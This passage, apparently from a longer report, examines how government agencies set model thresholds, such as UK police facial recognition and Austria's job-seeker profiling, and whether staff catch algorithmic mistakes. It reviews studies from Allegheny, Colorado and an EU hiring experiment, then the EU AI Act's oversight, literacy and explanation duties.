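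The police also had choices between the two extremes. On the laboratory's pictures, at a threshold of 0.85, the system missed 2.6% of the people who were in the collection and returned a stranger in 0.2% of searches for people who were not in it. It is unknown whether 0.85 would work as well on security camera images, but the same test on old searches could show this.

### The Home Office's defence

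The Home Office argues that wrong results need not lead to wrong decisions. Its *Summary* of the laboratory's results (2025) says that a trained operator and an investigating officer look at every possible match, and that they must always find other evidence before acting. It also says that the software found the right person in more than 99% of searches at the threshold police use. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what that threshold was. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where at least 2.7% of searches for people outside the collection wrongly returned a match.

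This is a reasonable argument for a low threshold. If officers reliably reject wrong matches within minutes, each one does little harm, while a missed match could leave a rapist unidentified. According to the council's documents, no force had reported a wrongful arrest from these searches by November 2025. That record offers limited reassurance because nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. POST links the technology to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

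Human review also leaves the inequality in place unless reviewers are better at rejecting wrong matches for the groups that get more of them. At a threshold of 0.8, about 990 of every 10,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database would return a wrong match, compared with about ten for white women. If reviewers reject 95% of these matches in both groups, about 50 remain for Black women and, on average, fewer than one for white women. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't show how many wrong matches reviewers catch.

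The defence also assumes that investigators know how much a match proves. The police inspectorate's report of November 2026 found that some did not know the results were "intelligence rather than evidence" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests*, 2026).

Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that the reversal raises the question of whether the technology "only becomes useful if users accept racial and gender biases". With this software at these settings, police did face something like a choice between usefulness and less bias, though better software could make that choice easier.

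### New software needs a new threshold

Setting a threshold means choosing one of the trade-offs a model offers, and a better model offers better trade-offs. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database ran version 5.5 of its software when the current version was 5.9. The manufacturer told the publication that its upgrades had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias.

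The Home Office has chosen a different product, made by Idemia. Its *Summary* of the tests on the Idemia software (2025) says that the software can search accurately at settings with no significant differences between groups. In December 2025, the Home Office expected the system to be in operation during 2026, but its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says that forces will be able to introduce it from 2027.

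Police cannot carry their old threshold over to the new system, because each product has its own scale. Some live camera systems use a threshold of 0.6. Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* describes the laboratory's tests of another live system, Corsight's Apollo 4, at thresholds of 50, 55 and 63. Dividing 55 by 100 would not show whether a Corsight camera set at 55 is stricter than one of the other cameras set at 0.6.

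The tests on Apollo 4 found no statistically significant differences between groups at thresholds of 55 and 63, but that doesn't rule out real differences. At a threshold of 0.85, the police database software returned a stranger in 1.2% of searches for Black women and in none for white women. The laboratory judged the differences at that setting too small for its test to establish as significant, though a larger test might have confirmed them.

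### Two cut-offs for Austrian job seekers

A threshold can also decide who gets help. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a model that sorted job seekers into three groups by their chances of finding work. Doris Allhutter and colleagues describe it in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (2020). The model made two predictions for each person:

| Group | Rule |
|---|---|
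| High chances | At least a 66% chance of working for 90 days or more in the next seven months |
| Low chances | Less than a 25% chance of working for 180 days or more in the next two years |
| Middle | Everyone else |

The AMS planned to focus its more expensive support, such as training courses, on the middle group. People with high chances would probably find work without it, and the AMS would send those with low chances to a cheaper kind of support.

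The cost rule cannot justify these cut-offs, because the probability of finding work doesn't measure how much someone would gain from a course. A course might raise one person's chance from 24% to 40% but do nothing for someone who starts at 26%. The AMS would need evidence of how its courses affect each kind of client. Without it, a cut-off of 25% is mainly a decision about how to spend a limited budget. Raising it to 30% would move people out of the middle group even though their circumstances hadn't changed.

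Counsellors could disagree with a classification but could not change the cut-offs. Outsiders could still argue about the cut-offs because they knew the values and the definitions behind them. Allhutter and colleagues questioned whether an agency should give less support to people whom the labour market already treats badly. British critics of the police threshold could not debate it in the same way because nobody would disclose it.

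Austria's data protection authority banned the system in August 2020, before its planned national introduction, and a federal court lifted the ban that December. In December 2023, the Supreme Administrative Court overturned the federal court's ruling without finally deciding whether the system could be used. It sent the case back, partly to establish how far counsellors' decisions would depend on the classification.

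### Why people accept a model they can adjust

A practical reason to let frontline staff adjust a model is that they may also be more willing to use it. At the Danish Business Authority, a team leader thought that caseworkers' control over thresholds had helped the agency adopt machine learning. Experiments support the idea that control can have this effect.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew to be imperfect. Some had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged if they chose it, while others could adjust them. People were much more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and their own forecasts were more accurate as a result. They were also more satisfied with the process.

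People who could move a forecast by only two percentile points were about as willing to use the model as people who could move it by ten. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that participants wanted some control but did not particularly want more.

This finding is useful to an agency but also a little worrying. The agency could let staff make small adjustments and gain their cooperation without letting them do much damage. It could also give them a control that hardly affects anything, and then cite their satisfaction as evidence that they understand and approve of the model. People in the experiments did not have to understand how the model worked to feel better about it.

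The experiments are only indirect evidence about thresholds, because the participants were not officials and each adjustment changed one forecast about one student. A caseworker who moves a threshold changes what happens to every company the team receives. That makes it harder to justify giving one person control of the threshold merely because they would like the model better.

### The official, the team, the managers or a public rule

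Suppose two caseworkers share a queue, one with the threshold at 0.2 and the other at 0.6. A company that scores 0.4 faces an investigation only if its file goes to the first caseworker. Neither the founder nor the public has any reason to accept that difference. An official often knows something important about a case, such as that an address belongs to an accountant, but can use that knowledge by overriding the flag and recording why. Moving the threshold instead would apply a judgment about one company to all the others.

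Teams are better placed to propose a change. They know how long a review takes and what a false flag does to the person who receives it, and they may notice a new type of fraud before managers do. But a higher local fraud rate is not in itself a reason for an office to lower its threshold. If fraud is twice as common in one city and the scores are calibrated there, they already reflect the higher risk, and more of the city's companies will score above 0.2. A lower threshold would mean investigating the city's honest founders on weaker evidence than founders elsewhere. If the scores are too low because the model has missed a local pattern, the agency should correct the scores.

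A better reason for a local threshold is that mistakes do more harm in some offices than in others. If a flag delays a registration by a day in one office and by six weeks in another, a false flag does more harm in the slower office, which should use a higher threshold until it gets more staff.

Local knowledge matters more in face searches, because a similarity score does not reflect how many people the software searched or how likely the right person is to be among them. Detectives who compare a picture with 50 known burglars will find far fewer chance lookalikes than those who search 19 million custody images. A single national threshold could be too strict for the small search and too loose for the large one. Police could still have one policy that sets a threshold for each kind of search and gives the measured error rates.

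Managers can treat offices equally and match the number of flags to the number of staff, but they feel some consequences of a threshold more strongly than others. In the British case, police chiefs set one threshold for every force, which made the decision consistent but not accountable. The forces that lost leads could complain to the chiefs. The people at risk of wrongly becoming suspects mostly didn't know they were in the results, and the regulator that might have spoken for them didn't know about the bias, so it is not surprising that the complaints came from the forces.

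Elected politicians or a regulator could set the threshold instead, since the choice determines whose mistakes matter more. But a law that fixed it at 0.9 would go out of date with the next software upgrade, and 0.9 might be far too strict or too loose for another product. A better public rule would limit the mistakes. For example, when police search for people who are not in the database, the rule could allow the software to return a stranger in no more than one in 200 searches (0.5%) for any ethnic group, and for the men and the women within it. On the laboratory's pictures, the current software would pass this test at 0.9 but fail at 0.85, where the rate for Black women was 1.2%. Politicians would then have to defend missing about 8% of the people police were looking for.

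For a fraud model, the public rule could state how many honest companies the agency is prepared to investigate for each fraud it finds. Data scientists could turn this number into a threshold and update it as the model changes. Publishing the number might help a few fraudsters stay below the threshold, but they would also need to know their own scores.

These considerations favour dividing the decision. A public body should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake and set limits that no office may exceed. Managers should choose one threshold for each task within those limits, publish its error rates and record every change. Teams should be able to demand a review by presenting evidence from their cases, and individual officials should be free to override a flag but not to move the threshold. This process is slower than letting a caseworker adjust the threshold, so when the harm is urgent,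 managers or a local office should be able to stop using the system while they investigate. Essex Police paused its live cameras after it identified possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### What the British government proposes

The police currently choose the threshold. In a written answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026), the Home Office minister Sarah Jones said that a chief constable sets the database threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council. The chief constable has to balance fairness between groups against the need to find true matches. The Home Office issues no guidance on thresholds.

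On 4 November, the Home Office published the government's response to its consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026). It promises a law with specific powers and duties for users of facial recognition, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The accompanying announcement adds a legal code of practice and compulsory independent testing for bias. If a force refused to comply, the body could ask a court to stop it using the technology.

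These commitments leave open who will set thresholds. The new body could cover thresholds in its standards, but the government has not explained how the body will develop those standards. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked how national technical and operational standards would emerge and who would judge whether each use of the technology was acceptable.

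Compulsory testing will achieve little unless the rules also cover the threshold. With the same software and photographs, the laboratory's results for the police database would look like a pass at 0.9 and a clear failure at 0.8. A force could buy a product that had passed its test and then run it at a threshold where it would have failed.

The Home Office says that the recommended settings for the Idemia software will be based on the laboratory's tests and other evidence, but that the police can consider later national changes "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complain about too few leads, police chiefs could lower the new threshold much as they lowered the old one. A code of practice could require them to tell the regulator first and to publish the error rates for each group at both settings.

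## Whether staff catch the model's mistakes

The Home Office defends its threshold for face searches partly by pointing out that an operator and an investigating officer check every match. Agencies often defend imperfect models this way. The defence works only if the people checking can tell wrong results from right ones.

### The case against relying on human checks

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that staff usually can't catch a model's mistakes. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The documents rarely cited evidence that such oversight works, and most of the research Green found suggests that it doesn't.

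Some officials accept wrong results. Police in London judged live facial recognition matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. Others reject good advice. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

The London officers' behaviour is an example of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when other available information shows it to be wrong. This bias might lead a screener to investigate a family only because the score is high, or to close a worrying report because the score is low.

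Green also thinks that relying on overrides makes little sense. An agency that expects staff to overrule a model often should improve the model or stop using it. Promising that a person will check each result makes a bad model look safe and gives leaders someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false face match, their chief said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective had done poor work, but the department's leaders had chosen to use the system.

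A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may be weighing something the score leaves out, so the override isn't necessarily a mistake, though the racial differences are harder to defend.

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, objects that opaque models make it harder to hold officials to account, even when an official takes the final decision. A court or ombudsman must be able to find out what the official did, hear why, and impose consequences. When an official uses a model, the court also has to examine how the model reached its result and how much that result influenced the official. If an ombudsman asks why a caseworker investigated a particular company, the caseworker can describe the file but can't explain why an opaque model picked that company out of thousands. Busuioc therefore wants public bodies to prefer interpretable models.

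### When Allegheny's tool showed the wrong scores

A technical fault in Allegheny County provided a rare test of Green's claim in cases involving real families. After the county began using its child abuse screening tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score, though most of the errors were small.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had seen and done. They excluded reports that the law required staff to investigate, leaving 11,802 referrals.

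The screeners did pay attention to the tool. Among families whose correct score made an investigation "mandatory", meaning that only a supervisor could approve closing the case, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards. But the screeners did not follow it blindly:

| What the screen showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| A score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
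| A score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| A "mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
| A "mandatory" label that the correct score did not justify | 57% |

The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. When investigators visited families whose score of 11–15 was too low, they accepted more than half for services, compared with 15% of the other families with scores in that range.

Staff were not as good at correcting scores that were too high. They clearly corrected them only near the top of the scale, and even there they investigated most of the families with an unjustified label. Some of those families may have needed a visit because of what the caller had said. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland courts in which clerical errors had changed some recommended sentences. Judges there, by contrast, tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh but were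 more likely to accept ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

The study is good evidence that the Allegheny screeners kept using their own judgment, but it doesn't show that they could spot a faulty score. They had heard the call and could read the family's records, which the fault had not changed. Anyone who formed a view from those sources and gave the score only some weight would have investigated more of the families with misleadingly low scores, even without noticing that the scores were wrong.

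De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have found the fault if the tool had shown the facts behind each score. But staff might also have trusted the display and stopped reading the original records, which would have made the fault more dangerous. Another reason for caution is that these screeners learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less practised at reading the records.

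The recalculated scores are also an imperfect standard. Some differed from the originals because information about the family, such as who the alleged perpetrator was, had changed since the call. In those cases, the original score may have been right given what the county knew at the time.

### Racial gaps with and without the screeners

Another group of researchers asked what would have happened in Allegheny if the tool had made the decisions alone. They published their results in 2022 and repeated the analysis that April, after the county sent them better data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, give the corrected figures for cases in which staff had a choice:

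| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (calculated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The conclusion that screeners reduced the tool's racial disparity is true in comparison with the tool alone. Screeners kept the tool from widening the racial gap in their own decisions, but that gap hardly changed after the tool arrived.

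Part of the difference also comes from the researchers' cut-off for the tool, which would have led to investigations of 58% of all children. If the tool had selected only the children in its "mandatory" group, it would have selected 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. That gap of 11.7 points would still have been wider than the staff's, but by much less.

The corrected data reversed another finding, that the tool alone was more accurate than staff using it. In the original analysis, the tool was accurate for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. In the new one, the tool was accurate for 48.4% and staff for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was more accurate.

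Even with perfect data, there would be a problem because the researchers judged staff by the outcomes the tool predicts, not by whether a report needed investigating at the time. They compare this to judging players at "a game they are not actually playing". The smaller racial gap is a real finding, but it doesn't prove that staff caught the tool's mistakes.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest evidence in favour of human oversight comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which reports a trial with 4,681 children in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate. They could see a 1–20 risk score like Allegheny's for only about half of the households, chosen at random. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

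The model was a regression that used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's history with child protection. It did not use the new report. Staff knew what went into the model and what it predicted, but the screen did not show why a particular score was high or low. Using the model was voluntary, and teams recorded the score in at least 73% of cases in which it was available.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records, which the agency did not control. They combined six kinds of visit that can be signs of abuse or neglect, such as injuries and avoidable emergencies, into one index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose team could see the score. The difference is modest, about a ninth of the gap between children who were placed in foster care during the trial and those who were not. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

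Teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They did not investigate more families, or investigate high-scoring children more often. Without the tool, children who would have scored 20 but whose cases the teams closed went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. With the tool, harm to such children was only 0.1 standard deviations above the average. So when teams overruled a high score, the children they left alone were mostly no worse off than the average child in the trial.

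The discussion notes may help explain how this happened. When teams had the score, they wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from having to piece together the family's history, so they could concentrate on what was new. Almost all the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

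The results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in the harm index at least this large about 5% of the time, and a fall in injuries at least this large about 7% of the time. The researchers planned to measure all six kinds of hospital visit but did not specify in advance how to combine them. They found no clear change in how often people reported the children again or how often the authorities removed them. The study is also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, who developed the tool.

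The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, because the law did not allow it. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores, using assumptions that favoured the tool. Staff with the tool still did slightly better under realistic assumptions, but the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. The tool alone would also have investigated Hispanic and low-income children more often than staff did.

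### Following advice that fits one's beliefs

Staff without automation bias may still catch only some kinds of mistake. They may show selective adherence, which means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. The Dutch police officers who trusted a recommendation more when it matched their own judgment showed a similar pattern.

Survey experiments in the Netherlands tested both tendencies. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. This is evidence against a particular tendency to defer to algorithms, but participants could still have followed bad advice from either source.

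In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear in a later experiment with civil servants, which took place soon after a national scandal over an algorithm that had discriminated against parents claiming childcare benefits. The scandal may have made officials more alert to the risk of discrimination.

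Selective adherence would be hard to detect from an agency's override rate. Caseworkers might reject half of a model's wrong flags overall, but most of those against Danish founders and few of those against foreign ones. Their review would then reduce the model's mistakes while making them more unequal between the two groups.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people resist a model they know to be discriminatory (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made 12 decisions, choosing between two applicants for a job or loan each time. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or played a game that tested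 whether they would repay money. Participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

About a third of the participants decided without a model. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" model that used both. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected the grade, so participants with the generic model could see it raise a man's grade because of his gender.

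The warning and explanation did not make participants resist the generic model, which they followed to the same extent as the fair one. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women, while those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. In its summary of the experiment, the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

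Yet these participants often overruled the model. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Their overrides also did not remove the fault they had been warned about.

The participants were not public officials, and each earned only a few euros from choices that had no effect on anyone's career. A caseworker who could harm a real family might take a warning more seriously. Still, the experiment gives reason to doubt that staff who know a model's limits will act on that knowledge.

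### Why the results differ

Staff are more likely to improve on a model when they know something it doesn't. The Allegheny screeners had the caller's account and the correct records, and the Colorado teams had the new report. In the European experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the models only the information that participants could see, so a participant who overruled a grade was weighing the same facts differently, without new evidence. The same is true of an operator who checks a face match by eye.

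Researchers disagree about whether a model should include everything essential to a decision. Green says that if a model leaves out something essential, the agency should add it or stop using the model, because people are bad at balancing a score against other considerations. Grimon and Mills think that leaving the new report out of the Colorado model may have helped, since it gave staff a clear job that the model could not do. Their trial shows that staff can combine the score with the report, at least in teams. But nobody tested a version of the model that included the report, which might have done better still.

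Having enough time probably also helps staff catch mistakes. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which complex tasks and time pressure made people rely too much on automated advice. In Colorado, the score helped most in the quarter of cases that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Those cases were also harder, so the trial can't show whether the extra time made the difference. It does suggest that an agency would lose much of the benefit if it used the score to justify shortening difficult discussions.

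Staff also need to learn how their decisions turned out, but often they don't. The participants Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that without such feedback they couldn't judge the model's performance or their own. The Portuguese job counsellors never found out whether they had been right to change a rating. A child protection team that closes a report may hear nothing more unless someone calls again.

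Feedback can also mislead staff. Busuioc describes how a model that wrongly marks an area as high in crime can bring in more police, who then make more arrests there. An officer who looks at the arrest figures will think the prediction was right. To check it, police would need a measure that doesn't depend on where they patrol, such as a survey of victims.

Making a model harder to overrule has mixed effects. Allegheny's screeners still closed about a third of their "mandatory" cases despite the approval rule, but they might have corrected more mistakes if closing a case had been easier. American judges and the participants in the European experiment could overrule the advice freely, and often did so badly. Making overrides easy helps when staff have better information than the model, but otherwise it lets their own biases affect more decisions.

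An agency could ask staff for a short reason both when they follow a flag and when they reject it. If they have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the model is easier. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggests that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions.

### Training staff in a model's limits

There is little evidence that better training helps staff catch a model's mistakes. Green cites a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which found that automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify a system's output. Much of the research on automation bias comes from settings such as aircraft cockpits, so it may not apply to a caseworker who has an hour to read a file.

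Before the trial, the Colorado staff were trained in their model's limits, using examples in which the score was a poor guide. The law requires an investigation if the caller clearly describes sexual abuse, even though a child with no history might get a low score. Staff should also close a report if the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect, even though a child with a long history might get a high score. At the end of the trial, supervisors still remembered that the score only summarised the past.

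This is a good way to train staff because it teaches them what to do when the score and the report conflict. But the same trained staff handled both groups of families, so the trial can't show how much the training contributed. The European participants received a warning about discrimination but no such practice, and later asked for better guidance on when to overrule the model. The lack of practice may be one reason the results differed, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell.

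An agency could test whether training helps staff catch the model's mistakes by training some randomly chosen teams a few months before the others. It would then count how many wrong flags and how many correct flags each team rejected. It would need both counts because training that only made staff more suspicious would lead them to reject more correct flags as well as more wrong ones.

### How good the checking needs to be

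Defenders of human oversight can accept most of Green's evidence and still reply that imperfect checking may be better than none. At a threshold of 0.2, the model in the invented example flags 250 honest companies and 150 frauds, and misses 50. If a missed fraud is four times as bad as a false flag, these errors are equivalent to 450 false flags.

Suppose caseworkers review the flags and clear 150 of the 250 honest companies the model flagged, but also mistakenly clear 15 frauds. That leaves 100 false flags and 65 missed frauds, so the total cost still falls to 100 + (4 × 65) = 360, leaving aside staff time.

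If they instead clear 30% of the companies in each group, as they would on average by choosing at random, the cost rises to 175 + (4 × 95) = 555, and the agency would have done better without their review. At these costs, review is worthwhile only if staff clear more than four honest companies for each fraudulent one. Few agencies could tell whether their staff meet this standard, because they rarely follow up the cases staff clear.

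The Colorado trial is the best evidence that real staff can do well enough. It shows that a team with a score can protect children better than a team without one, though nobody can yet show that the team also does better than the score alone. The trial does not refute Green, who describes the potential of better oversight as an open question and wants agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works and to get public approval before they use an algorithm. The trial is a good example of the evidence this rule would require.

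Busuioc's objection would still apply after a successful trial. The Colorado model was a regression, but an opaque model might also help teams choose which children to visit. Officials could then show that their decisions were better on average but be unable to tell a family why its score was 20.

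## What the law requires staff to understand and agencies to explain

An agency has a legal duty to make sure that its staff understand a system well enough to use it, and a separate duty to give reasons to the person it has made a decision about. It can meet one duty and fail the other, because a caseworker who knows a model's error rates may still send a letter that doesn't explain the decision.

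European Union law has detailed rules on what staff must understand and what agencies must explain. These rules don't bind the American child protection agencies or the British police, but they are a good test of how far a legal system will accept knowing a model's limits in place of knowing how it works.

### The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems

Most of the duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, concern systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists many systems that frontline staff use, such as tools that assess eligibility for public benefits, estimate the risk that someone will reoffend or recognise faces at a distance. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system, and deployers, who use it.

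| Article | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could reduce it |
| 14 | Mainly the provider | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs correctly and override them |
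| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| 4 | Both, for every AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy |

An agency can be both provider and deployer. Under the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, a public authority that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider. The Danish Business Authority, which has its own lab, would therefore have to write instructions for its caseworkers if its models were high-risk. Its fraud score may not be high-risk, because Annex III's entries on benefits and credit concern people, not companies.

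Article 14 comes closest to legally requiring staff to know a model's limits. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, but they need not be able to follow its calculations, so an opaque model could comply. The provider has to make understanding possible and the agency has to choose trained people, but neither has to prove that those people understand the system or test whether they can predict its mistakes. The requirement on automation bias may achieve little if it only makes staff aware of the bias, because warnings did not help in the European hiring and lending experiment.

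Accuracy figures in the instructions hold only for the threshold at which the provider measured them. In the invented example of 10,000 registrations, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.2 cuts the share of flags that are correct from 75% to 37.5%, so the instructions staff read would be out of date. Article 13 does not expressly require figures for every threshold, so an agency that plans to change its threshold should ask for them before it buys the system.

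For remote facial recognition, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider this requirement disproportionate.

### AI literacy after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 of the EU AI Act has applied to all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, since February 2025. Its original text, quoted in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy* (2024), required providers and deployers to do what they could to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff.

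The EU weakened this duty in July 2026 through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Organisations now have to take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". According to the preamble, the old duty did not suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller enterprises, but the weaker duty also applies to large public bodies such as national benefits agencies.

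The measures must still take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and whom they will use it on. A general online course about chatbots would therefore probably not be enough for caseworkers who score benefit claimants. But an agency that ran a suitable course would probably comply even if half the caseworkers still confused precision with recall afterwards. Article 26 will be stricter for high-risk systems, because the people who oversee them must actually have the necessary competence.

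Other changes in the European Union's regulation could help agencies learn a model's limits. An agency that turns a general tool into a high-risk one, for example by using it to rank benefit claimants, becomes its provider. The original supplier must then tell the agency about the tool's known limitations and failure modes, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out such a use. The regulation also lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. Without data on students' origins, for example, nobody could measure how the Dutch student finance agency's scoring sheet affected those with a migration background. However, the article that allows this processing does not require agencies to look for bias.

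### When the duties begin

Articles 13, 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them, along with the rest of the Act's main rules for high-risk systems:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems in the areas listed in Annex III, including benefits, policing and biometrics | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device | 2 August 2028 |
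| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use when the rules began to apply and have not changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

Most of the tools that caseworkers and police officers use would fall under the first date if they were new. The last date matters more for tools already in use. A benefits agency that starts using a scoring system in November 2027 and does not change its design could have until August 2030 to comply.

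It is unclear whether moving a threshold would end that grace period. The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the text from Osborne Clarke defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in its first formal assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A new threshold doesn't alter the purpose, but it can increase the number of wrong flags to double or more. An older system may never have had a formal assessment in which to plan for the change.

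The delay stems from late technical standards, which the Act relies on to show providers how to comply. The bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

### The argument for a human standard

The duty to give reasons is much older than the AI Act and exists in some form in most European legal systems. In Denmark it already covers decisions that staff make with the help of a model. *What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) argues that this duty is enough and that lawmakers should not create a stricter one for machines.

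Their example is a parent who cares for a seriously ill child at home. Danish municipalities must compensate such parents for lost earnings if the child's illness is "serious, chronic or long-term". Suppose a municipality refuses because it does not consider the illness serious. The parent needs to know how the law defines "serious", which facts about the child the municipality relied on, and why those facts did not meet the definition. With that information, the parent can send a new medical report or argue that the municipality has misread the law, and a court can decide who is right.

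Even a complete causal explanation of what happened in a caseworker's brain would not show whether a refusal was lawful. Olsen and colleagues think a model's mathematical weights are irrelevant for the same reason. They support more open algorithms, but reject the view that an agency may use a model only if its algorithm is transparent. They also don't think it is enough to involve a person, since a caseworker who signs a refusal without giving legal grounds has not explained it.

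To maintain this standard, they propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A caseworker and a model each draft a decision on the same case. A senior official, who doesn't know which draft is which, completes the decision using the more convincing one.

The proposal would catch a model whose drafts cite the wrong rule or ignore an important fact, but it would not show whether the stated reasons affected the model's result. A model could be more likely to refuse parents from a certain district and still produce a good paragraph about the child's symptoms. Human officials can do this too, but Danish law requires the reasons they give to be the true ones. Language models now write fluent official letters, so a convincing draft is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than it was in 2019.

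In *Thoughts on the Black Box* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), three of the scholars acknowledge other limits. Their proposal suits routine decisions that follow earlier written cases, but harder cases may need more. People might also distrust a standard letter from a machine that they would accept from a person. The argument also assumes that the reasons agencies now give are good enough. The typical refusal they describe contains standard text about the rules and a vague statement that the applicant did not meet them, so holding machines to the same standard as people could make these inadequate explanations permanent.

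### Explaining the part that the model played

Article 86 of the AI Act goes further than the human standard. It lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" when an agency bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in Annex III and the decision seriously affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role in the procedure as well as the main elements of the decision. In the Danish example, the parent could ask whether a score had influenced the refusal, even if the letter gave good legal grounds.

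The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the Digital Omnibus postponed the article that determines which systems are high-risk, so an agency could argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027, or later for an older system.

The EU's general data protection law already gives people a related right when a decision about them is automated. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated the customer's finances as too weak. The customer wanted to know how the assessment worked.

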